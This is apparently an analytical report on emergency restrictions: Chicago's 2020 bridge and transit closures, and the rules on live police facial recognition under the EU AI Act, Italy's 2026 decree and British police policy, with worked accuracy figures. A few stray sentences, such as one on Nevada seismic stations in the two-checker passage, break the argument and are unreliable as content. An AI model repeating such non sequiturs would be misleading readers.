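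The orders contradicted one another. Lightfoot's curfew required everyone downtown to go home, but protesters said the raised bridges and suspended CTA service had trapped them. Officials pressed the CTA to get people out of the area after stopping the services they needed to leave. CTA staff had to persuade officials to let some buses run.

The closures also harmed people far from the protests. Active Trans heard from residents who walked several miles or cycled as many as 25 to get home from work or reach relatives. Others paid more than $30 for a ride. Disabled people who depended on the door-to-door service could not fetch groceries or see a doctor, because the transit agencies' rules do not allow it to run when buses and trains are stopped. According to the Metropolitan Planning Council's *Petition for Racial Justice for Chicago Transit Agencies*, the city also sharply cut its downtown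 bicycle-hire scheme, and the public had little notice when stations closed.

The argument for the closures is that looting was under way and would have been easier to stop if fewer people arrived. Lightfoot, who watched the Wabash bridge on a video feed, told the watchdog that it was "literally like a battlefield". Block Club Chicago's *Lightfoot Says Raising Bridges This Summer Was Right Decision* (2021) reports that she defended her decision the day after the findings came out and did not rule out doing it again. She had already raised the bridges a second time later that same summer.

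Her own police gave her little support. Brown said that clearing the bridge took too much time away from dealing with the looting. Senior officers disagreed about whether the raised bridges had helped, and many thought they had hindered police movements. Looters also moved to residential neighbourhoods, where they damaged many locally owned shops. On this evidence, the case for the closure was weak on necessity as well as proportionality.

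Haste caused some of the damage. With a plan, the city could have kept one bridge and one train line open as a way out, told commanders in the field, and waited until the Wabash bridge was empty. WTTW News' *City, Chicago Police Were 'Unprepared' for Protests, Unrest* (2021) reports that a court-appointed monitor also found that the city lacked the necessary coordination between agencies. But better planning would not have answered the objection that keeping South Siders out of the centre of their own city treats everyone from a large area as a suspect.

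A raised bridge can also get stuck. In September 2026, a bridge on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive stayed up for more than four hours after a scheduled lift for a boat because heat had expanded its parts (Mayes-Osterman, 2026, *Chicago River bridge gets stuck after lifting for boat to pass*). In May 2020, the city raised bridges with flooded and untested machinery while crowds and police were on both sides of the river, and a stuck bridge could have kept an ambulance from reaching them.

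### What courts have tested

Apparently no court has ruled on whether BART could lawfully cut phone service or Chicago could lawfully raise its bridges against a crowd, though courts have ruled on related matters. The appeals court in EPIC's case decided only what DHS could keep secret. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups argued to the FCC that SOP 303 itself fails the Constitution's free speech standards, but no judge seems to have ruled on that question.

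In the closest precedent, San Francisco's police chief wrote to a telephone company in 1961 that a man who sold horse-racing tips was using his phones for illegal bookmaking, and asked it to disconnect him. The Supreme Court of California held that police must first satisfy an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause, and that the customer must have a prompt chance to contest the disconnection afterwards. It would be odd to require a judge's approval to disconnect one suspected bookmaker but not a platform full of commuters. But the bookmaking case involved no immediate danger to life, so it does not settle what officials may do in an emergency.

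Later litigation in Chicago has concerned police conduct. The Coalition (2024), a filing in the federal case on reforming the city's police, covers the department's policy on crowds and mass arrests. Someone hit with a baton on the Wabash bridge has a familiar kind of claim against the officer, but someone who walked home for three hours because the trains had stopped would find it much harder to say which right the city had violated and what the loss was worth.

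These measures also escape court review because they are brief. California now lets people petition a court to restore service that officials have cut off from them, but a passenger who lost her signal at 4 p.m. would have had it back before a judge could hear her case. She might still sue over the lost hours, but challenging a written policy such as BART's would be more useful, because a court could rule on it before the next protest.

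## Live facial recognition under EU law: a judge's approval and the urgent exception

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each search under these exceptions in advance, but in an urgent case police may start the search and request approval within 24 hours. California similarly requires officials to ask a judge before they cut off a crowd's phones, unless lives are in immediate danger.

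The rule is a compromise. During the negotiations, a cross-party majority in the European Parliament voted for a total ban, while national governments pushed for police exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

### Whom police may look for

Article 5(1)(h) lets police use live facial recognition only to:

- search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
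- prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat, whether present or foreseeable;
- find or identify a suspect in a serious crime that the Act lists in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list in Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking and sabotage. It does not include shoplifting or joining a banned march.

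A terrorist attack need only be foreseeable, while other threats to life, such as a gunman, must be imminent. Police could therefore arguably search for a known bomb-maker weeks before any attack.

In every case, Article 5(2) lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. After an anonymous bomb threat, for example, they cannot scan a station for anyone who seems suspicious, because they first need a suspect and a picture.

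Ordinary identity checks do not need this approval. According to the Act's preamble (unofficial copy on Springlex), an officer may use software to identify someone who refuses to give their name, or an injured person who cannot.

### The steps before the cameras start

Under Article 5(5), police can rely on the exceptions only after their country has passed a law that allows live facial recognition and sets detailed rules for its use. A country may allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Without such a law, a live search is unlawful even when there is a credible bomb threat.

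The ban does not bind Ireland or Denmark, because both countries have opt-outs from rules on police work made under the data protection article of the EU treaties. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives that article as the ban's legal basis.

Once a national law exists, the procedure has several steps, some of which can wait in an emergency.

| Step | Who takes it | Can it wait in an emergency? |
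|---|---|---|
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Police | No |
| Register the system in an EU database | Police | Yes, but without undue delay |
| Send a reasoned request | Police | Yes, for up to 24 hours |
| Approve or refuse | Court or independent authority | Yes, with no fixed deadline |
| Notify the regulators | Police, under national rules | It follows each use |

In the rights assessment, police work out who will pass the cameras, how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. Police must complete this step even in urgent cases, so a force that starts considering live facial recognition only during a bomb threat has started too late.

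The request must weigh the harm that would follow without the search against its consequences for everyone whose rights it affects. Under Article 5, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority decides, and its decision binds the police. That authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the period, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. A request to search for one particular man at the central station until midnight could pass, but a request to search for anyone on a police wanted list in the city centre all summer should not.

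Police must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. These regulators report each year to the European Commission, which publishes totals, including how many requests the courts and authorities decided and the results. Article 5 does not require police to tell the people they scanned.

### Starting without approval

Under *Recital 35* in the Act's preamble, published on the European Commission's AI Act website, police may skip prior approval in urgent cases only when getting it in time is effectively and objectively impossible. They should keep the search to the absolute minimum and explain in their request why they could not ask earlier. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not bind police as an article does.

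If the authority refuses, Article 5, as published by the compliance company Prighter, requires police to stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs of the search. According to *Recital 35* in DATUREX's copy of the preamble, police must delete what the system itself captured but may keep input that they acquired lawfully under another law. That exemption would usually cover a station's ordinary security recordings.

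The 24-hour limit applies only to the request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a search could continue for days while a judge considers the request, unless national law is stricter. The article requires data to be deleted if the request is refused. A search without a request would be unlawful, but the article has no separate instruction for when a request is late or never made.

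### A bomb threat at six o'clock

Suppose a country has passed the necessary law and its police have completed the rights assessment. One evening a caller threatens to bomb the capital's central station.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The caller says a bomb will go off within the hour |
| 18:10 | Police trace the phone to a man whose photograph they hold |
| 18:20 | They switch on face matching at the station, with his picture as the only one on the watchlist |
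| 18:45 | The system sends an alert; officers stop and search a traveller, who turns out to be someone else |
| 20:00 | Officers finish searching the station and find no bomb |
| 11:00 next day | Police ask a court for approval |
| 15:00 | The court refuses; police switch off the matching and delete the data |
| 18:20 | The deadline for the request passes |

The court refuses because a duty judge was available by telephone all evening. If police had rung at 18:10 and the judge had taken 15 minutes, they would have had an answer at 18:25, five minutes after they actually started. A country with a fast duty judge therefore has much less need of the urgent exception. If the only judge had been unreachable until 19:00, the police would have had a good case for starting without approval, because waiting would have delayed the search until after the bomb was due to go off.

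The police met the 24-hour deadline with more than seven hours to spare, but the search was far from minimal. At a steady 2,000 people an hour, the cameras compared about 41,000 faces with the suspect's picture between 18:20 and 15:00. If police had switched the matching off at 20:00, when they found no bomb, the cameras would have compared about 3,300. Police might have had a reason to continue, since the suspect was still free, but they would have had to show that he remained a danger to that station.

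The refusal can reverse only part of what happened.

| Consequence of the search | After the refusal |
|---|---|
| Face data that the system captured | Police delete it |
| The alert and other results | Police delete them |
| Ordinary security recordings | Police may keep them if another law allowed them |
| What officers remember about who was there | Nobody can delete it |
| The traveller's search and missed train | He may seek compensation, depending on national law |

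Deletion could even harm the traveller. If he complains about the search, the police will already have had to destroy the alert, which is the best evidence of why officers chose him. They could protect him by keeping a written record, without face data, of when the alert came, what the officers did and how they found out it was wrong.

Deletion would be a harder question if the officers had found drugs in his bag. The drugs would not be an output of the system, but the officers would not have found them without it. Article 5 does not mention such evidence, so a national court would have to decide whether a prosecutor could use it.

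### Acting on a match

Even during an approved search, an alert alone is not enough to arrest someone. Article 5(3) prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. An arrest clearly has such an effect, but a brief stop to check someone's papers may not, so the rule might not have prevented the traveller's delay.

The word "solely" also allows a very weak check. If an officer glances at the two pictures and agrees with the software, the decision is technically no longer based on the output alone. Article 14(5) is stricter, requiring at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

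If two checkers each wrongly accept one false match in five, and their errors are independent, only one false match in 25 will get past both. The real gain is probably smaller, because both checkers look at the same pictures and a close lookalike may fool them both. Similarly, one communications fault affected three seismic stations in Nevada.

However, police may not have to follow the two-person rule, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The practical argument for an exception is that if the second check takes 30 seconds, someone walking at a normal pace covers about 40 metres, enough to leave a platform. That justifies following the person while the second officer looks, but it is a poor reason to detain them on one officer's word. The rule is also not yet in force, because the EU has postponed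 the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027.

### Italy's decree

Italy is one of the first countries to write these exceptions into national law. Before it did, police could search only recorded footage for faces, as the Hermes Center (2026), a digital-rights group, explained in March. Ministers approved a first draft of the decree on 10 June 2026 and a revised text on 4 August. The resulting Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September came into force on 30 September, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news article.

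Article 8 covers live searches for prevention. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, an analysis of the text approved in August, the request comes from a city's police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or of the financial police, or the head of a central police service. The public prosecutor in the district capital decides. The purpose must be to prevent a specific threat or to find a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale con IA, come funziona e cosa dice il decreto?* (2026) reports that an earlier version described the threats as serious, such as a terrorist attack or a danger to people's lives or safety.

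A judge decides whether police may use live facial recognition to find a suspect or a fugitive during a criminal investigation. TecnoAndroid's *Riconoscimento facciale AI, la polizia lo usa dal 30 settembre* describes this procedure, which the decree adds to the code of criminal procedure.

| | Prevention and missing people | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Senior police officer | Prosecutor |
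| Who normally approves | Prosecutor | Judge |
| Longest first period | 15 days | One week |
| Extension | A further 15 days | According to the needs of the case |

Some reports gave the judge a larger role. On the evening ministers approved the text, before it was published, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) announced a double check by prosecutor and judge. The division in the table seems more likely. In Domani's *L'Ai entra nelle indagini*, former magistrate Nello Rossi says approvals under the final decree depend on the prosecutor "and/or" the judge. Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition* also reports that the government specified the prosecutor where a parliamentary committee had used the broader term "magistrate".

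Whether a prosecutor is independent enough is debatable. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about telephone records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation may not authorise access to those records for it. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not answer to a minister, and a preventive search may begin before an investigation exists. But the same office could later prosecute the person found.

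In Italy, police treating the bomb threat as urgent could instead telephone the prosecutor at 18:15 and start the search at 18:20. According to Virgilio's *Riconoscimento facciale con l'AI*, the July draft gave police 24 hours to send a reasoned request and the prosecutor another 24 to answer it. At 2,000 people an hour, police could compare 96,000 faces before anyone had to approve the search. Gli Stati Generali's *Approvato il decreto legge sul riconoscimento facciale*, on the August version, mentions confirmation within 24 hours, which would halve that number.

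The telephone call weakens the case for urgency, because police who can reach the prosecutor to announce a search can usually ask for permission in the same call. It is hard to see how approval was then "impossible" to obtain. One possible answer is that the prosecutor has to approve with a written, reasoned decree, which takes longer than a call. Italy could avoid this delay by letting the prosecutor approve orally and write the reasons afterwards. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Camera dei Deputati, Italy's lower house, includes the oral procedure among its eight topics.

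### What becomes of the databases

Italian police may compare faces only with a database they build for that search. They must delete it when the legal time limit expires and may not reuse material from an earlier authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The decree also forbids them to collect faces from the web in bulk. Without such rules, a watchlist could grow with every emergency and soon include people with no connection to the current one.

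The rule on deletion after an unauthorised search is less clear. Under the August text, police must shut down the system, delete the data and not use the results if the prosecutor refuses or the legal conditions are not met. This goes further than Article 5, which mentions only refusal. But the Italian text makes an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" and does not list the cases this exception covers.

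Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Italy's data protection authority warned about this exception on 14 July. The authority endorsed the draft on condition that the law define when police may keep such data, but the government left the exception open. The exception seems to come from Recital 35, which exempts only input from deletion, such as an ordinary security recording. The Italian text says "data", which could cover more. A narrower text would let police keep the station's usual recordings and require them to delete every face comparison.

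For recorded footage, the decree lets police store the faces of people entering certain places and events and link them to the names on their tickets. The data is deleted automatically after seven days, and police may run the face search only after a crime. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, argued against the June draft that this merely delays the recognition and that collecting the faces beforehand is still mass surveillance. The government can reply that nobody learns who was there unless a crime occurs, but spectators who have done nothing still have to give up their data and trust the police to delete it.

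Refusal also has a weaker effect on searches of recorded footage. Under the text that Cimmarusti quotes, police must delete the results unless they are evidence of a crime. Police who expect to find such evidence therefore have less to lose by searching without good grounds.

### Practice in six countries

On the day Italy's decree came into force, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published a report on police use of remote biometric identification. Researchers analysed the law, interviewed police and other experts, observed police work and surveyed the public, according to *Data protection, privacy and new technologies*, a summary on FRA's website. Biometric Update lists the countries covered as France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands. ABC Color's news agency report, *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación* (2026), adds Ireland.

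The agency accepts that the technology is useful for fighting crime and finding missing people. Its main criticism is that legal protection varies from country to country. Some governments have not yet passed the necessary rules or set up the authorities to supervise police. David Reichel, one of the report's writers, told the news agency that it was often unclear which techniques police were using and how, though he accepted that some operations need secrecy.

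About 1,000 people answered the survey, at events or in other public places. 37% feared that someone might use the data for unauthorised purposes, and 29% said that knowing about the technology might lead them to skip a demonstration. The sample was small and people do not always do what they tell an interviewer, so the 29% figure is a rough guide to how many would stay away. Even a much smaller share would matter, because the people who stay away may not be on any watchlist.

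FRA wants a comprehensive law, defined purposes, independent oversight and a rights assessment in place before police use the technology. It also wants limits on identifying people at peaceful gatherings. The need for such limits is shown by Hungary, where police used biometric scanning to monitor people at the Budapest Pride march in 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*. Attending a march is not a crime listed in Annex II, so it could not by itself justify a live search under the Act.

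France has legalised software that is designed to detect events such as a crowd surge, a fire or an abandoned bag, and does not identify faces. It tested the software at the 2024 Paris Olympics. After an anonymous bomb threat, police have no picture to search for, so finding the bag would be more useful than facial recognition. Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, told TechRadar that such software is "fundamentally unreliable", but a false alert about a bag does not put a named person under suspicion.

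### Are the exceptions narrow?

Governments defend the exceptions as narrow and necessary. Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, says the technology supports officers and people make the final decisions, according to L'Eco Vicentino's *Il Governo accelera sul riconoscimento facciale con l'IA*. In the same article, Terzi, a politician from the governing party, argues that the decree respects both the AI Act and the constitution. The strongest support for their position is the text of Article 5, which requires police to have a particular person to look for, a defined place and period, and evidence that satisfies someone outside the force. Perhaps no milder measure could find an abducted child among thousands of travellers in time.

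Filippo Sensi, an opposition senator, called the decree another brick in a coming police state. Padella objects that 15 days is not a strict limit if police can renew it. The July draft allowed repeated 15-day extensions, but according to Il Sole 24 Ore, the August text allows only one. If that is right, the government met part of Padella's objection, though 30 days is still a long time for an exception meant for urgent threats.

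The more serious weakness is the word "foreseeable". In a country that has been on high alert for years, a terrorist attack is always foreseeable in some sense. The requirement to target a specific person should stop police from using that general fear to justify permanent scanning, but Article 5 sets no maximum number of people on a watchlist. If police asked to search for 500 suspected extremists at every main station, the only limit would be the authority's view of what is strictly necessary.

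Police can also avoid the rules for live searches by waiting. To prevent this, the Act counts a search after a short delay as live, but it does not set a limit in minutes. A search of recorded footage falls under Article 26(10), which myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)* reproduces. The article forbids untargeted searches and requires police to delete the data if approval is refused, but it allows searches for crimes outside Annex II and gives police 48 hours to seek approval. Berthélémy sees no meaningful difference for human rights between the two kinds of search. That is mostly right for a protester whom police identify the next morning, but only a live search lets officers stop someone on the spot, so a false alert can do immediate harm.

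FRA's researchers, quoted by Biometric Update, saw "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine". MOW's *Chi è che fornisce i sistemi di sorveglianza e chi ci guadagna* reports that in October 2026, after riots in Milan, Italy's governing party advertised AI facial recognition as a way to identify masked rioters. The party referred to people who commit crimes and to use within the limits of the law, so this does not prove that anyone has misused the decree. But it was promoting the technology for public disorder within weeks of a law that ministers had defended by citing terrorism and missing people.

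The yearly totals will show how often authorities refuse requests. A low number would be hard to interpret, because police might ask only when they have good grounds, or prosecutors might approve whatever they receive. The share of searches that begin without approval would be more informative, but Article 5 does not require the reports to count those searches separately.

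## British live facial recognition: police approval and the officer who checks the match

British police approve their own live facial recognition searches, whereas EU law requires approval from a court or an independent authority. A senior officer approves each deployment of the cameras and its watchlist, and a second officer, on the street, decides what to do about an alert. Parliament has passed no law specifically on police facial recognition, so forces rely on general powers and their own policies.

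The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used live facial recognition since 2016. Its current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) sets out the policy's main rules. The Met expected to update the policy by March 2026, but according to its website, the existing documents stay in force during the review.

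### Approving a deployment

An officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing to an Authorising Officer. The application must fit one of three purposes, which also determine where police may place the cameras and whom they may search for.

| Purpose | Where | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot for crime or missing people | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the area's main types of crime, serious-crime suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders; at a missing-person hotspot, missing people |
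| Protecting critical infrastructure or a public event | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access points | Includes people convicted of terrorism offences, suspects who threaten public safety, people banned from the area |
| Acting on specific intelligence | Where a particular person is likely to be | Includes serious-crime suspects, missing or vulnerable people, victims of serious crime |

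A public event qualifies for live facial recognition only if the Met has intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. The Met deployed the technology on this ground at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, and on the infrastructure ground for several hours at Heathrow Airport that November.

The Authorising Officer then applies three tests of proportionality: whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the effect on everyone who walks past. The officer must refuse if the deployment fails any of these tests. Once the cameras are running, another officer, the Silver Commander, must keep checking that the deployment is still necessary and can stop it at any time. The software immediately deletes the face data of people who do not match, and the Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours.

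The intelligence ground best suits an emergency. If police learn that an armed man is probably heading for a certain station, they can look for him there. Most deployments are much broader. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, examined 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 and found that the watchlists had between 13,419 and 19,199 entries. The Authorising Officer for such a deployment approves a general search for wanted people, which would be hard to fit within the EU's exceptions.

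### The urgent procedure and the railway pilot

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, started a pilot in February 2026 in a division that includes Croydon in south London. The force's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) repeats much of the Met's wording and requires the authorising officer to be a superintendent or higher. In urgent cases an inspector or chief inspector may approve the deployment, but must inform a superintendent "as soon as reasonably practicable". The superintendent then decides whether the deployment continues, changes or stops.

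This approval comes later, but from within the same force and without a fixed deadline. The grounds for urgency are fairly wide. They include an imminent threat to life, an imminent threat of serious harm to people or property, and a short-lived opportunity to gain intelligence or advance an investigation, if it is serious enough. California's urgent exception for cutting phone service is narrower, because it covers only immediate danger of death or serious injury.

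Suppose someone stabs a passenger on a train and escapes into a large station. A security camera has recorded his face, but nobody knows his name. The transport police normally put only custody photographs on a watchlist. In exceptional urgent cases, the Gold Commander, who is in overall charge of the deployment, may add a picture from a security camera. The commander must first record why the threat is imminent and why other methods would not be enough. According to the policy, a poor picture makes the software less accurate and may cause more false alerts.

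An inspector could approve this search within minutes, but preparing the watchlist and cameras may well take longer unless a camera mast and a trained team are already nearby. The force's head of intelligence or a deputy has to approve the watchlist, and staff have to test the equipment on site.

The Gold Commander may also act as the authorising officer, so the person who wants the operation to succeed can decide whether it is proportionate. Combining the roles removes even the internal check that a second superintendent would provide, though a busy force might reasonably want to avoid finding two senior officers for every deployment.

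The pilot's watchlists did not initially include missing people. British Transport Police planned to consider adding them after further privacy and equality assessments. The initial rules did not cover a search for an abducted child, one of the most common examples that supporters of facial recognition give.

The policy requires the force to publish the watchlist size, threshold, alerts and estimated number of faces for each deployment. However, the trade publication Biometric Update gave no figures for the railway pilot in two reviews of British results, in October and November 2026, so it is unclear how well the pilot worked.

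### The officer on the street

When the software finds a possible match, a trained Engagement Officer sees the face from the camera next to the watchlist picture. The officer considers whether the light, the person's appearance or the system itself could have caused the alert, and then decides whether to approach the person.

Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but officers who think the match is plausible are generally expected to speak to the person. An alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, a search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first, but they may arrest an uncooperative person before making them if they honestly believe they must.

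The policy therefore requires officers to do more than glance at two pictures before they use their legal powers. But it allows a single officer to make the decision, whereas the EU's AI Act will in principle require two people to verify a match separately. The officer also checks the match quickly, because the matched person is walking away.

A wrongful arrest in January 2026 shows that an officer can look at the pictures and agree with a wrong match. Police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after the software linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. The match came from a search of recorded images, which usually leaves officers more time to check than a live alert does. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition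 rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The force also acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed.

### The similarity score

The software scores how similar each passer-by's face is to each watchlist picture, and sends an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The Met used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, briefly tried 0.62 that July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The scores are on the software's own scale, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Only testing can show how often alerts at that score are wrong.

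As with earthquake warnings, a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more misses.

The size of the watchlist matters too, because the software compares every passer-by with every picture on it. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. Holgate and Farbey give the results:

| Pictures on the watchlist | False alerts |
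|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 faces |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 faces |

Both results correspond to about one false match in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a watchlist of 15,537, the average in the 130 deployments, would produce a false alert for about one face in 3,900.

The Met's live results have been better than that. It recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces from January to early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6. The false alert rate has fallen further since the Met raised the threshold.

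### Why rare targets matter

Even with a low false-alert rate, false alerts can outnumber correct ones if few of the people who pass the cameras are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the software flags 90% of those ten and one in 10,000 of the others, it will produce about nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

Right alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

Wrong alerts = 99,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

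An officer who receives one of these 19 alerts has a 47% chance of looking at the right person, even though the software wrongly flags only one innocent passer-by in 10,000. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Wanted people among 100,000 | False-alert rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
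| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The last row uses the highest false-alert rate that British Transport Police consider acceptable in most situations. A system could therefore meet the force's standard while 11 out of 12 of its alerts were wrong.

An emergency search for a single suspect resembles the third row, but a watchlist with only one picture also produces far fewer false alerts. At one false match in 60 million comparisons, scanning 100,000 passers-by would almost never produce one. Police could therefore lower the threshold somewhat to reduce the chance of missing the suspect, and still get few false alerts. They would have less room to do this if their only picture was a blurred one from a security camera, and the low false-match rate would not protect someone who closely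 resembles the suspect, such as a brother.

### What the deployments produced

Most alerts in London are now correct. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, summarises the Met's figures for the year to September 2025, which show 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, false alerts flagged ten people. That is about one alert in 200. Police arrested none of the ten and did not stop four of them.

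The system used to be much less reliable. In ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights*, Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, said a 2019 independent study of the London trials had found it "81% inaccurate". The percentage refers to alerts, not to everyone who passed the cameras. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

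Results vary a good deal between places. In Croydon, the Met tried fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture for six months instead of its usual vans. Computer Weekly reports that officers monitored the cameras remotely and switched them on only when other officers were in the area. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the Met reported over 170 arrests and one false alert. Biometric Update gives the figures for Hampshire and Suffolk.

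| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 32 at most |
| Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | Over 170 | About 36 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments | 406,001 | 26 | 6 |
| Southampton, four deployments | 61,394 | 9 | 15 |
| Suffolk, three deployments in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | 5 |

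The Southampton deployments also produced 20 confirmed alerts. In Suffolk, two of the four arrests happened during a deployment in which the software sent no alerts. Officers who stand on a busy street for hours will make some arrests anyway, so arrest counts can exaggerate what the cameras contributed.

One false alert in Croydon is an excellent result, but it is hard to estimate a rate from a single event. Even if the true rate were as high as one in 85,000 faces, scanning 470,000 faces would still occasionally produce only one false alert.

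### The people the software misses

Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past these cameras unrecognised. The Met's 2,067 correct alerts are consistent with a system that recognised 90% of the wanted people who passed and missed 230, or one that recognised 70% and missed 886.

Police can estimate the share by adding volunteers to the watchlist. British Transport Police describe such a test, in which officers and staff walk past the cameras and the force counts how often the software recognises them. This does not fully reproduce the real task, because the volunteers are not trying to hide their faces. In a crowd, such as at a station during an evacuation, some people block others from view, and the software may skip frames when it has too many faces to process.

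Wanted people can also avoid the cameras. Police announce deployments in advance and put up signs, and the transport police have to leave a reasonable route around the cameras. The figures do not include anyone who takes that route.

The number of arrests does not show how many people were convicted, or how many the police would have found anyway. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that resulted from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The same article reports that crime around Croydon fell significantly while the fixed cameras were in use, though extra officers or a wider fall in crime could also have caused this.

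The effect on black Londoners is also unclear. Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were black. If half of the people passing the cameras had been black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times, and a lower share would make chance a less likely explanation. The 2023 laboratory tests found no statistically significant difference by race, but even software that was equally accurate for every race could produce this result if black people made up a large share of the watchlist, because a false match usually involves two people who look alike.

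### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. He is a black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

Officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone and they checked police records about his brother. South West Londoner reports that the stop lasted 30 minutes and that he had shown several identity documents.

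The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers can look very similar. It is more troubling that the human check worked as intended, with an officer noticing that the alert might be wrong, and the officers still continued the stop. A clearer rule would have helped, under which the person stopped is free to leave once an officer doubts the match, unless some other fact supports the match.

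### The High Court's ruling

Thompson and Carlo took the Met to court. The Met replaced its policy while the case was under way and paid Thompson to settle his original claim over the stop. The judges therefore considered only the new policy, which they ruled lawful on 21 April 2026, and did not decide whether the officers had treated Thompson lawfully.

The legal question was only whether police use of live facial recognition had a basis in law clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, as is required of any measure that interferes with privacy or the freedom to protest. In 2020, in an earlier case brought by Ed Bridges against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had ruled that the force's rules failed this test because they left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where.

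The claimants argued that the Met's policy still gave officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its policing district for crime or for the rate at which crime is rising. Because an area can qualify either way, hotspots could in theory cover up to half of London. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, estimated that hotspots made up 47% of the city and that access routes brought the total to 85%. The Met put hotspots at 25% of the city, and the parts of them where it could actually set up cameras at 7.6%.

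Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's evidence because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether it is arbitrary. A clear rule can cover most of a city. They held that the limits on purpose, people and place work together, and that the duty to consider proportionality restricts every deployment. They also accepted that officers may use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, because the policy ties that experience to a specific question about crime levels.

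This reasoning is convincing on clarity but weaker on the size of the watchlist. The judges wrote that adding names makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, as long as the watchlist could find someone. Their faces are scanned however long the list is, but in the laboratory results in the same judgment, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. Each added name therefore slightly increases the chance that police stop the wrong person.

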